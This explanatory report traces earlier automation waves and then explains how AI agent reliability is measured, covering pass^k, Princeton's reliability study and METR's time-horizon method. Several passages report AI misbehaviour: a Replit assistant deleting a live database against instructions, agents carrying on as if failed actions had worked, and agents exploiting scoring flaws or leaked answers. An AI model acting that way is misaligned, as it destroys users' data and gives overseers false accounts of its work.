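In 2015 Amazon began letting outside developers build "skills" for Alexa, its equivalent of phone apps, which could call a taxi, run a quiz or read out a recipe. Developers had produced more than 100,000 skills by September 2019, but few found a regular audience. VoiceLabs, a company that sold analytics to voice developers, reported in January 2017 that 69% of the 7,000 or so skills then available had no more than one customer review. Reviews are a crude measure of use, since most people never write one, but VoiceLabs also found that a person who tried a new voice app had only a 3% chance of using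 it in the second week.

People did use the built-in functions. *Music, Search, and IoT* (Ammari, Kaye and colleagues, 2019) analysed 193,665 commands from 82 Alexa devices and 65,499 from 88 Google Home devices. The most common uses were playing music, searching for information and controlling household equipment such as lights. These requests are short, and the user finds out at once whether they worked. If Alexa plays the wrong song, the user can ask again.

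Errors matter more in shopping, because a misheard order can cost money and take days to correct. The Information reported in August 2018 that only about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice that year, and that about 90% of those buyers had not done so again. This may have less to do with errors than with the fact that many people want to see a product and compare prices before they buy, which is awkward on a speaker without a screen. Such a speaker also cannot display a list of skills, so users had to remember which ones were available and which phrases started them.

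Siri was hard to extend for another reason. John Burkey, a former Apple engineer, told the *New York Times* in 2023 that Siri depended on an enormous database of words and phrases. He said that adding some new phrases could mean rebuilding the whole database, which took up to six weeks, and that more complicated features could take almost a year. His account may not describe every period of Siri's development, but it resembles the history of XCON, which was hard to change once many additions had accumulated, even though each was simple to describe.

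### Process-automation robots

RPA did not need to understand customers. It spread because companies had many programs that could not exchange data, and a robot could copy information between them without changing the programs. The British company Blue Prism sold its first product in 2003, but rapid growth came much later. Gartner estimated that worldwide RPA software revenue rose 63% in 2018 to $846 million, growing faster than any other part of the business software market. In 2022 it forecast revenue of $2.9 billion for that year.

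O2, a British mobile phone operator, was one of the best-documented early users of process-automation robots. In 2010 it began testing them on two simple, high-volume tasks, one of which was moving a customer's number to a new SIM card. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) reports that by April 2015 the company had more than 160 robots handling 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month across only 15 core processes. It puts the three-year return on investment at between 650% and 800%. O2 did well by picking a few repetitive jobs that were large enough to repay the cost of building and maintaining the robots.

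Screen changes disrupt these robots because a robot typically finds a button through a stored description, which might include its label and its position in the window's structure. After an update, the description may match nothing or match a different button. Developers can reduce the risk by choosing features that seldom change and by making the robot check that it has the right page open, but they cannot eliminate it because another company usually decides when the program changes. A company with one robot may tolerate an occasional repair, but if 50 robots use the same order system, a single update can stop all of them at once.

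Articles about robotic process automation (RPA) often repeat that 30 to 50% of projects fail. The figure comes from *Get ready for robots* (2016), a brochure in which the consultancy Ernst & Young wrote that it had seen "as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail". Later writers often drop the words "as many as" and "initial", which turns an upper range for first attempts into an average for all projects. The brochure did not define failure or describe a sample of projects. The firm attributed the failures to common management mistakes, not the technology.

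Ernst & Young sold advice on avoiding those mistakes, so it had a commercial reason to stress the danger. It may also have seen an unusual number of troubled projects, since companies in difficulty are more likely to hire consultants. The figure is reasonable evidence that experienced people saw many first attempts fail around 2016, but it is not a measured failure rate. It also can't be meaningfully compared with the percentage of tasks that an agent fails in a test, because it counts whole projects rather than single attempts.

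There is better evidence that RPA was hard to expand. *The robots are ready. Are you?* (2017), a survey of more than 400 organisations by the consultancy Deloitte, found that 53% had started to use RPA but only 3% had reached 50 or more robots. Deloitte also sells RPA services, many of the projects were new, and a small organisation may never need 50 robots. Still, most adopters reported that RPA met or exceeded their expectations for accuracy and productivity. A common result in those years was therefore a small number of robots that succeeded at their tasks but fell well short of automating a company's office work.

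### The three waves compared

The table below gives, for each wave, the period between an early commercial product and use by many organisations or households. The periods are approximate because the waves had no common definition of wide use. The expert-systems period starts in 1981, when researchers from Stanford University founded two of the first companies in the field. The middle column mainly covers voice assistants, because the chatbots of 2016 multiplied within a year but had little success with open conversation.

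| | Expert systems | Chatbots and voice assistants | RPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time from early product to wide use** | About 8 years (1981 to 1989) | About 6 years for simple voice commands (2011 to 2017) | About 15 years (2003 to 2018) |
| **What limited reliability** | Unusual cases that the rules did not cover, and out-of-date knowledge | Requests outside the script, and misheard speech | Changed screens, and inputs that the developer had not expected |
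| **What upkeep cost** | A trained team at DEC, with about half of XCON's rules changing each year | Up to six weeks to add some phrases to Siri; human staff for most of M's requests | Repairs whenever another program changes; no reliable average cost |
| **What survives today** | Business-rules software and product configurators | Music, timers, search and household controls; customer-service bots with menus | Robots for stable, repetitive work in older programs |

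## Reliability and how it differs from ability

Expert systems, scripted chatbots and process-automation robots mostly failed on cases their builders had not provided for. A language-model agent fails on such cases too, but it can also fail at a task it completed an hour earlier. One success shows that the agent can do the task, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent will do it again.

Many published test scores blur this difference because they come from a single attempt at each task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) criticises SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming problems, and WebArena, a test of web browsing, for this. An agent that scores 80% may always solve the same four-fifths of the tasks and always fail the rest, or it may have an 80% chance of solving each task. A shop's staff can learn to recognise the requests that the first kind of agent fails at and handle those themselves,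 but with the second kind someone has to check everything.

### Success at least once and success every time

Researchers can tell these cases apart by giving the agent each task several times and reporting two measures. One is pass@k ("pass at k"), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) traces its use to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on models that write code. It suits programming because automatic tests can identify a working version, and the others can be discarded.

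A customer-service agent can't simply retry, since a wrong refund has already gone out by the time anyone notices. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed, alongside τ-bench, their simulated shop and airline. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes pass@k, which measures whether retries can rescue a task, from pass^k, which measures whether success is reproducible.

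The gap between the two measures can grow quickly with more attempts. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on every task and its attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all eight attempts at a task is about 1 in 390,000, so its pass@8 is almost 100%. The chance that all eight succeed, its pass^8, is only 0.8⁸, or about 17%. If the agent instead always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the others, both pass@8 and pass^8 stay at 80%.

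Real agents fall in between. When Yao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024, it completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have succeeded reliably on some tasks and almost always failed others. The customer's instructions and the database were identical on every attempt, so the variation between attempts at the same task came from the random choice of words by the agent and by the model that played the customer.

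METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, described a similar mixture for OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. On tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, the model always solved roughly a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^8 on such tasks would be around a third, whereas an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would have a pass^8 of 0.4%.

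Newer models have the same problem to very different degrees. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to a program. Each model attempted every task 20 times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best single-attempt score, 66.5%, and completed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts (pass^20). The Chinese model Kimi-K3 trailed it by about nine points on single attempts, with 57.4%, and by about thirty on pass^20, with 17.6%.

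If Claude Opus 5 had had a 66.5% chance of completing every task, its pass^20 would have been only about 0.03%, so most of its successes were on tasks that it could complete nearly every time. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, was less consistent. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but its pass^20 was 10.9%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts but second on pass^20.

Li and colleagues calculated pass^20 by raising each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power. The result is somewhat higher than the share of tasks a model solved 20 times out of 20, because a task with 19 successes still scores 36% instead of zero. Yao and colleagues' method avoids this by calculating the share of possible groups of attempts in which every attempt succeeded. If an agent succeeds on four attempts out of five, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate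 of pass^2 is 60%, whereas squaring the success rate would give 64%.

A small gap between pass@k and pass^k can mean that an agent fails consistently. *DMAIC-Bench* tests agents on analytical tasks with several stages. In the group of tasks it labels "divert", 11 of 13 agents had no task that they solved in all three attempts. One of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, did not solve any of the 18 tasks even once, so its pass@3 and pass^3 were both zero.

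### Errors over many steps

Long tasks seem to make agents less reliable. Suppose a task has 70 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any error ruins the result. The agent then has a 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%, chance of finishing correctly. To finish 95% of such tasks correctly, it would have to get each step right about 99.93% of the time, which allows one error in roughly 1,400 steps. People often use this calculation to argue that agents cannot be trusted with long tasks.

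The arithmetic assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. A programming agent that runs its code and sees an error message can fix the line. If an agent with a 99% success rate per step notices and repairs half of its errors, it will finish 70% of the 70-step tasks. If it repairs nine out of ten, it will finish 93%.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Imagine 100 tasks of 70 steps each, with 70 errors among the 7,000 steps. If the errors fall at random, about half the tasks will contain at least one. But they might all come from ten tasks in which the agent misunderstood the request at the start and then made seven errors. The other 90 tasks would finish correctly, even though the success rate per step would still be 99%.

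Linked errors can also do harm, because an early mistake stays in the text that the model reads before every later step. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. In long conversations, Bing Chat held on to false claims after users had corrected it and sometimes became hostile. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length. An error rate measured on short tasks would have underestimated how often the system failed in long conversations.

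In the tests by Li and colleagues, the number of steps in a task was a poor guide to its difficulty. Retail tasks took an average of 4.4 actions and car insurance tasks 4.7, but the 14 models that the researchers had not trained further averaged 58.8% on retail and 33.2% on insurance. These models did better on hotel bookings than on insurance, averaging 39.6%, even though the bookings took 8.8 actions. The insurance policy was more than twice as long as the retail one, and Li and colleagues suggest that models may be more familiar with online shopping.

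In about 80% of failed attempts, on average, the main problem was that the agent did not recover from a tool error, a search that found nothing or an action the system refused. Sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. The share was higher for Claude Opus 5 (96%) and GPT-6 Astra (97%), partly because the strongest models rarely make other kinds of mistake, such as updating the wrong record. The figures still suggest that better recovery would help these agents more than slightly lowering their error rate at each step.

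### How the Princeton study measures reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University made the most thorough attempt so far to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They began with fields where failures can kill people, including aviation, nuclear power and rail signalling. Engineers in all these fields want a system to behave the same way each time, cope with disturbances, fail predictably, and do limited damage when it fails. The team turned these concerns into four dimensions and twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

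| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether the agent uses the same kinds of action each time |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether cost, time and the number of calls stay similar |
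| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy remains when tools time out or return errors |
| Robustness | Environment | How much accuracy remains when data formats or tool names change |
| Robustness | Prompt | How much accuracy remains when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent succeeds 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether it is more confident about its successes than its failures |
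| Predictability | Brier score | How far its stated confidence is from the actual results |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which it breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild its violations are when it does break a rule |

The team scores outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. Five successes in five attempts give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the agent got the same result every time. Each robustness score is the agent's accuracy under disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. For the Brier score, the team squares the difference between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), averages this over all tasks and subtracts the average from 1. An agent that is 90% confident and wrong therefore loses 0.81 on that task.

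The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide rare disasters. One of their examples is an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They measure safety risk as the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity.

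They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first was the 165-question validation set of GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants whose questions require an agent to browse the web, work with files and reason over several steps. The second was the airline part of τ-bench. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

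Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers set the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of each word choice, to zero where a model allowed it. They also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model then read the records and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

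### What the study found

The main finding is that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. Princeton's online database, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, covers the same 15 models. Their average accuracy on the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7% for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, to 80.0% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The table gives results for each benchmark, taken from Princeton's pages on Google's models and on GPT-5.5.

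| Model | Airline accuracy | Airline reliability | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.72 | 46.7% | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.81 | 52.5% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.86 | 76.2% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 79.2% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 62.8% | 0.79 |

Reliability started closer to its maximum than accuracy did and had less room to rise, so a fairer comparison is the share of the remaining shortfall that each new model removed. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the shortfall on the airline tasks fell by 53% for accuracy and 50% for reliability, so reliability barely lagged. On GAIA, the shortfalls fell by 61% and 38%. Rabanser and colleagues also found moderate reliability gains on the airline tasks and very small ones on GAIA. They suggest that consistent behavior is easier for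 an agent with a small set of tools and clear rules than for one searching the open web.

The overall score also combines dimensions that have improved by very different amounts. From Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.5 Flash, predictability rose from 0.43 to 0.81, while consistency rose only from 0.72 to 0.77 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.97. Predictability thus accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement in the overall score.

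Some of that gain comes from higher accuracy alone. An agent that solves 60% of tasks and always states 60% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.76, and one that solves 80% and always states 80% gets 0.84, although their confidence ratings don't indicate which tasks they will fail. GPT-5.5, with 79.5% accuracy on the airline tasks, also scored 0.84, so on this measure its confidence ratings were about as useful as stating its average accuracy for every task.

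Calibration has clearly improved, but discrimination, which a company would need to send doubtful cases to a person, has not improved everywhere. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In Princeton's results for the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 0.57 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.72. On GAIA, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.77, while the much more accurate Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 0.57.

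Consistency depended heavily on the kind of work. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 for consistency on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA. Most agents took similar kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is correct. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this may be because larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between attempts.

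Most models scored close to the maximum on robustness to technical faults, but some lost accuracy when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found many tool errors that agents did not recover from. The results probably differ because the two teams tested different things. An agent can often get past a timeout by trying again, but if a system rejects a booking change because the fare does not allow it, the agent has to find another solution.

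Safety improved the most. In Princeton's results for Claude 3 Haiku, the model broke at least one rule in 64% of cases on the airline tasks. GPT-5.5 did so in 6%. The average severity of violations fell only from 0.70 to 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models.

The main finding still holds after two corrections, but agents are more consistent than the first draft suggested. In *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about that draft, outcome consistency ranges from 30% to 75%. Readers then pointed out that the formula gave a score of zero to any task on which an agent's results varied at all. With the corrected formula, the averages across the two benchmarks range from 0.55 to 0.87. The team also discovered that agents could find the GAIA answers, for instance on websites that had copied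 them, and closed these loopholes.

The study has other limits. Twenty-six airline tasks are a small sample. The team used only one harness for each benchmark, and a better one might have given different results. Setting the temperature to zero may have made some agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. None of the 15 models is as recent as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether reliability simply follows ability

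Better models may make agents more reliable without special attention to reliability, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and can be fully confident every time. Princeton's data give this some support. The six most reliable agents in the tracker are also the six most accurate, and across all 15 the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.9. But reliability rises slowly with accuracy, by only about 0.03 for every ten percentage points.

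Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection for a perfect agent but reply that current models are far from perfect. They argue that two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. In the tracker, for example, one agent with an accuracy of 27.6% has an overall reliability of 0.76, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is almost twice as accurate, scores 0.73. Such exceptions show that a less accurate agent can be more reliable, but not that a company choosing among today's best models would often face that choice, since the three most accurate agents all have reliability scores between 0.84 and 0.86.

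The Princeton team also expects researchers to keep designing harder tests, so models will keep scoring well below 100%. That is a good reason to measure reliability in research, but it matters less to a shop, because refund requests do not get harder each year. An agent that keeps improving might eventually make so few mistakes on them that the pattern of those mistakes would hardly matter.

The acceptable number of mistakes depends on the work. In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that an agent working alone where the stakes are high would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being a concern. If a shop's agent handles 10,000 requests a month, 99% accuracy means about 100 mistakes a month, 99.9% means about ten, and 99.999% means about one every ten months. Rabanser and colleagues do not think language-model agents are on course to reach such levels,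 but they present this as their opinion and say that time will tell.

The researchers also calculate that agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years if reliability kept rising linearly. They reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take as much work as going from 90% to 99%. The assumption is reasonable, but the study does not test it. No agent in the tracker has an overall reliability above 87%, so there is no record yet of how hard the later stages are.

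### Faults that repeat and faults that do not

Faults in rule-based software usually repeat. Suppose a refund program has a 30-day limit and a programmer mistakenly excluded the thirtieth day. Every customer who applies on that day gets the same wrong answer. An engineer can reproduce the fault with one test, correct the faulty line and rerun the test. The program would score 1 for outcome consistency even before the repair. XCON's wrong and missing rules caused faults of this kind.

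Ordinary software also has some irregular faults. For example, two programs may occasionally damage a record by changing it at the same moment, and engineers can spend weeks trying to reproduce the problem. Such faults are the exception in rule-based software, whereas some variation between attempts is normal for an agent.

If an agent mishandles a particular refund once in 20 attempts, an engineer who repeats the request will probably see it succeed. The log of the original attempt records which tools the agent called and what they returned, but not why the model took a wrong action. Attempts can still differ when the temperature is set to zero. Rabanser and colleagues explain that tiny rounding differences, which depend partly on how many other requests the server is processing, can change the output.

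Repairs are harder to confirm for the same reason. An agent that fails one time in ten has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row, so five successes are weak evidence that a repair worked. To be 95% confident that the failure rate on a task is below 1%, an engineer needs about 300 successes in a row, or about 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%. The count starts again whenever the model or the instructions change.

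Safety engineers rely on much firmer guarantees. Standards for flight-critical software require deterministic behaviour (the same output from the same input), and aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In classical engineering, reliability is a system's probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say engineers cannot yet apply this definition to agents. Nobody has specified the range of requests an agent will receive or the conditions it will work in, and people may disagree about whether a correct result reached unsafely counts as a failure.

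Fixed limits in the harness, such as a refund tool that rejects any amount above what the customer paid, restore some of that certainty. But they cover only mistakes that someone has thought of and can define exactly. The refund limit would not stop the agent from refunding the wrong item if it cost the same as the right one.

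## The task-completion time horizon

A success rate means little unless readers know how hard the tasks were. It is also hard to track over several years, because models soon solve nearly every task in a test and researchers have to write a harder one. METR addresses this by measuring each task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

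The hours in a task-completion time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. People often misread them as how long an agent can work by itself. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Timing people and testing agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a few seconds. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only a set of examples to show the rules, takes just under an hour. Making a program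 for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

METR first paid professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For the 21 tasks without timings, they used researchers' estimates.

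These task lengths are rough. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR calculates that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Leaving out failed attempts also makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, and models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

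A person's familiarity with the project can matter even more. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The people METR timed were new to their tasks, so METR likens a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code well might need much less time.

METR staff then connect a model to a harness, adjust the setup on a small practice set, and run the resulting agent six times on each main task (about eight times in the original study). A program scores each attempt, and METR counts it as a success or a failure. Staff also look for attempts in which the agent passed by exploiting a scoring flaw, and correct the results.

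Each task has to be a single connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A multi-hour task is more like repairing a complicated program, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### From success rates to a horizon

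Agents generally succeed less often on longer tasks. In the original study, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success. For each agent, METR therefore fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% towards zero as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit the agent's results, and gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate:

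horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists its horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. At 80%, the formula multiplies h by (1/4)^(1/β). Since 25 minutes is about 18% of 137 minutes, β must be about 0.81. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. It also implies a horizon for every other success rate:

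| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR |
| 90% | About 9 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 95% | About 4 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 99% | About half a minute | Calculated from the curve |

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. To measure one accurately, it would need many more very short tasks, which are harder to design and time. The result would also be very sensitive to broken tasks. If one task in a hundred had a faulty scoring program, an agent that never made a mistake would barely reach 99%.

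The half-minute figure also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that success may instead decay with task length as a radioactive substance does with time. If GPT-5's success rate halved with every additional 137 minutes of human time, its 99% horizon would be about two minutes instead of half a minute. The two curves also differ at 80%, where the horizon would be 44 minutes instead of the logistic curve's 25.

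Failures on very easy tasks can distort the logistic curve. The curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so even a few failures flatten it, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. In its modelling note, METR shows this with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to nine.

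Fitting other reasonable curves reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR also found that a mistaken term in its calculation had made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting it in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. GPT-5's figures from August 2025 predate the correction, which is another reason to think half a minute may be too low.

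The standard fit also simplifies by treating repeated attempts at a task as independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a model's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas a fit of this kind would predict about 60%. The uneven results that METR described for GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon are therefore typical.

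### How fast the horizon has grown

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. That is about seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. Models therefore reached 80% success on tasks of a given length about 14 to 18 months after earlier models had reached 50%.

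Kwa and colleagues were more confident in this growth rate than in the horizon of any single model. If METR's tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long by a similar factor, which leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler tested this by varying the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

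The choice of tasks had a larger effect. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, expanded the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because the older models moved down and the newer ones up, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Part of the apparent acceleration therefore came from the new tasks, which METR thought probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

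| Tasks | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 170 | 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Original 170 | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Original 170 | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| 228 (January 2026) | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 228 (January 2026) | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| New suite with longer tasks (November 2026) | Latest estimate | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

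The best-known estimates of the doubling time are seven months, 131 days and 3.6 months, which correspond to growth of 3.3, 6.9 and 10 times a year. These estimates cover different periods, and on the original tasks, models released since 2024 already had a doubling time of 109 days, or about 3.6 months. The figures therefore fit a single speed-up in about 2024 at least as well as a continuous one, with the faster rate lasting through 2026. The faster rate was uncertain at first because Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models from 2024 and early 2025 to base it on.

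### Running out of long tasks

In 2026 the best models began to exceed what METR's tasks could measure. None of the 228 tasks would take a person more than about 30 hours. Thirty-one would take eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of those, and the rest were estimates.

The time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was already hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives it as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the exact number literally. The model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, so few remaining tasks could show the limit of its ability.

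Because there are so few long tasks, a handful can change the result considerably. When METR recalculated the 12-hour figure without the public tasks, it fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning research problems, all rated at eight hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the research problems. METR concluded that the model was probably just very good at this kind of work.

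Errors in human times also matter more at the top of the range. METR has probably overestimated the length of some of the tasks with the longest recorded times, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. METR's rough correction reduced the 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes, but METR could not rule out no reduction or a reduction of 60%.

In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The following month, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved, though it occasionally misread detailed instructions. METR thought the results were consistent with the existing trend, but it would have needed more hard tasks to find the model's limit.

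METR introduced such tasks on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal gives the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

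The earlier estimates imply a rate close to the published one. A 40-hour working week is about 11 times GPT-5's revised horizon of 214 minutes, or three and a half doublings. GPT-5 came out 15 months before the November update, so each doubling took at most a little over four months. This is only a rough check, because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks and "about a working week" is not a precise figure.

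The longer tasks make it possible to measure longer horizons, but most of their human times are again estimates. Errors in these estimates could distort the measured growth rate as well as the horizons. If researchers overestimate the times for week-long tasks by more than those for hour-long ones, the horizon will seem to grow faster than it does. But ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look too short and growth too slow. He could not test this without more data from METR.

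### Whether every doubling is equal

Every doubling has the same height on METR's graph, so going from 3 minutes to 30 looks like as much progress as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this with METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks. They estimated how difficult each task was for AI and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. Difficulty hardly increased between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. The step from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the step from 30 minutes to five hours.

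Their method predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's best version did on all 12 measures. It made the most difference for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest models, the two methods gave almost the same curves.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's graph. This is good evidence that the models' ability on these tasks has risen steadily, but it also means readers should not treat the units as exact. A month before METR released its new suite, Nguyen and Fithian warned that difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate on longer tasks. Week-long tasks might be only slightly harder for an agent than day-long ones, or much harder, so a doubling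 of the horizon could represent a small or a large improvement.

### Tidier than ordinary work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. To check how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a situation that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This suggests that messiness lowers an agent's horizon without slowing the horizon's growth, at least for tasks that a program can score.

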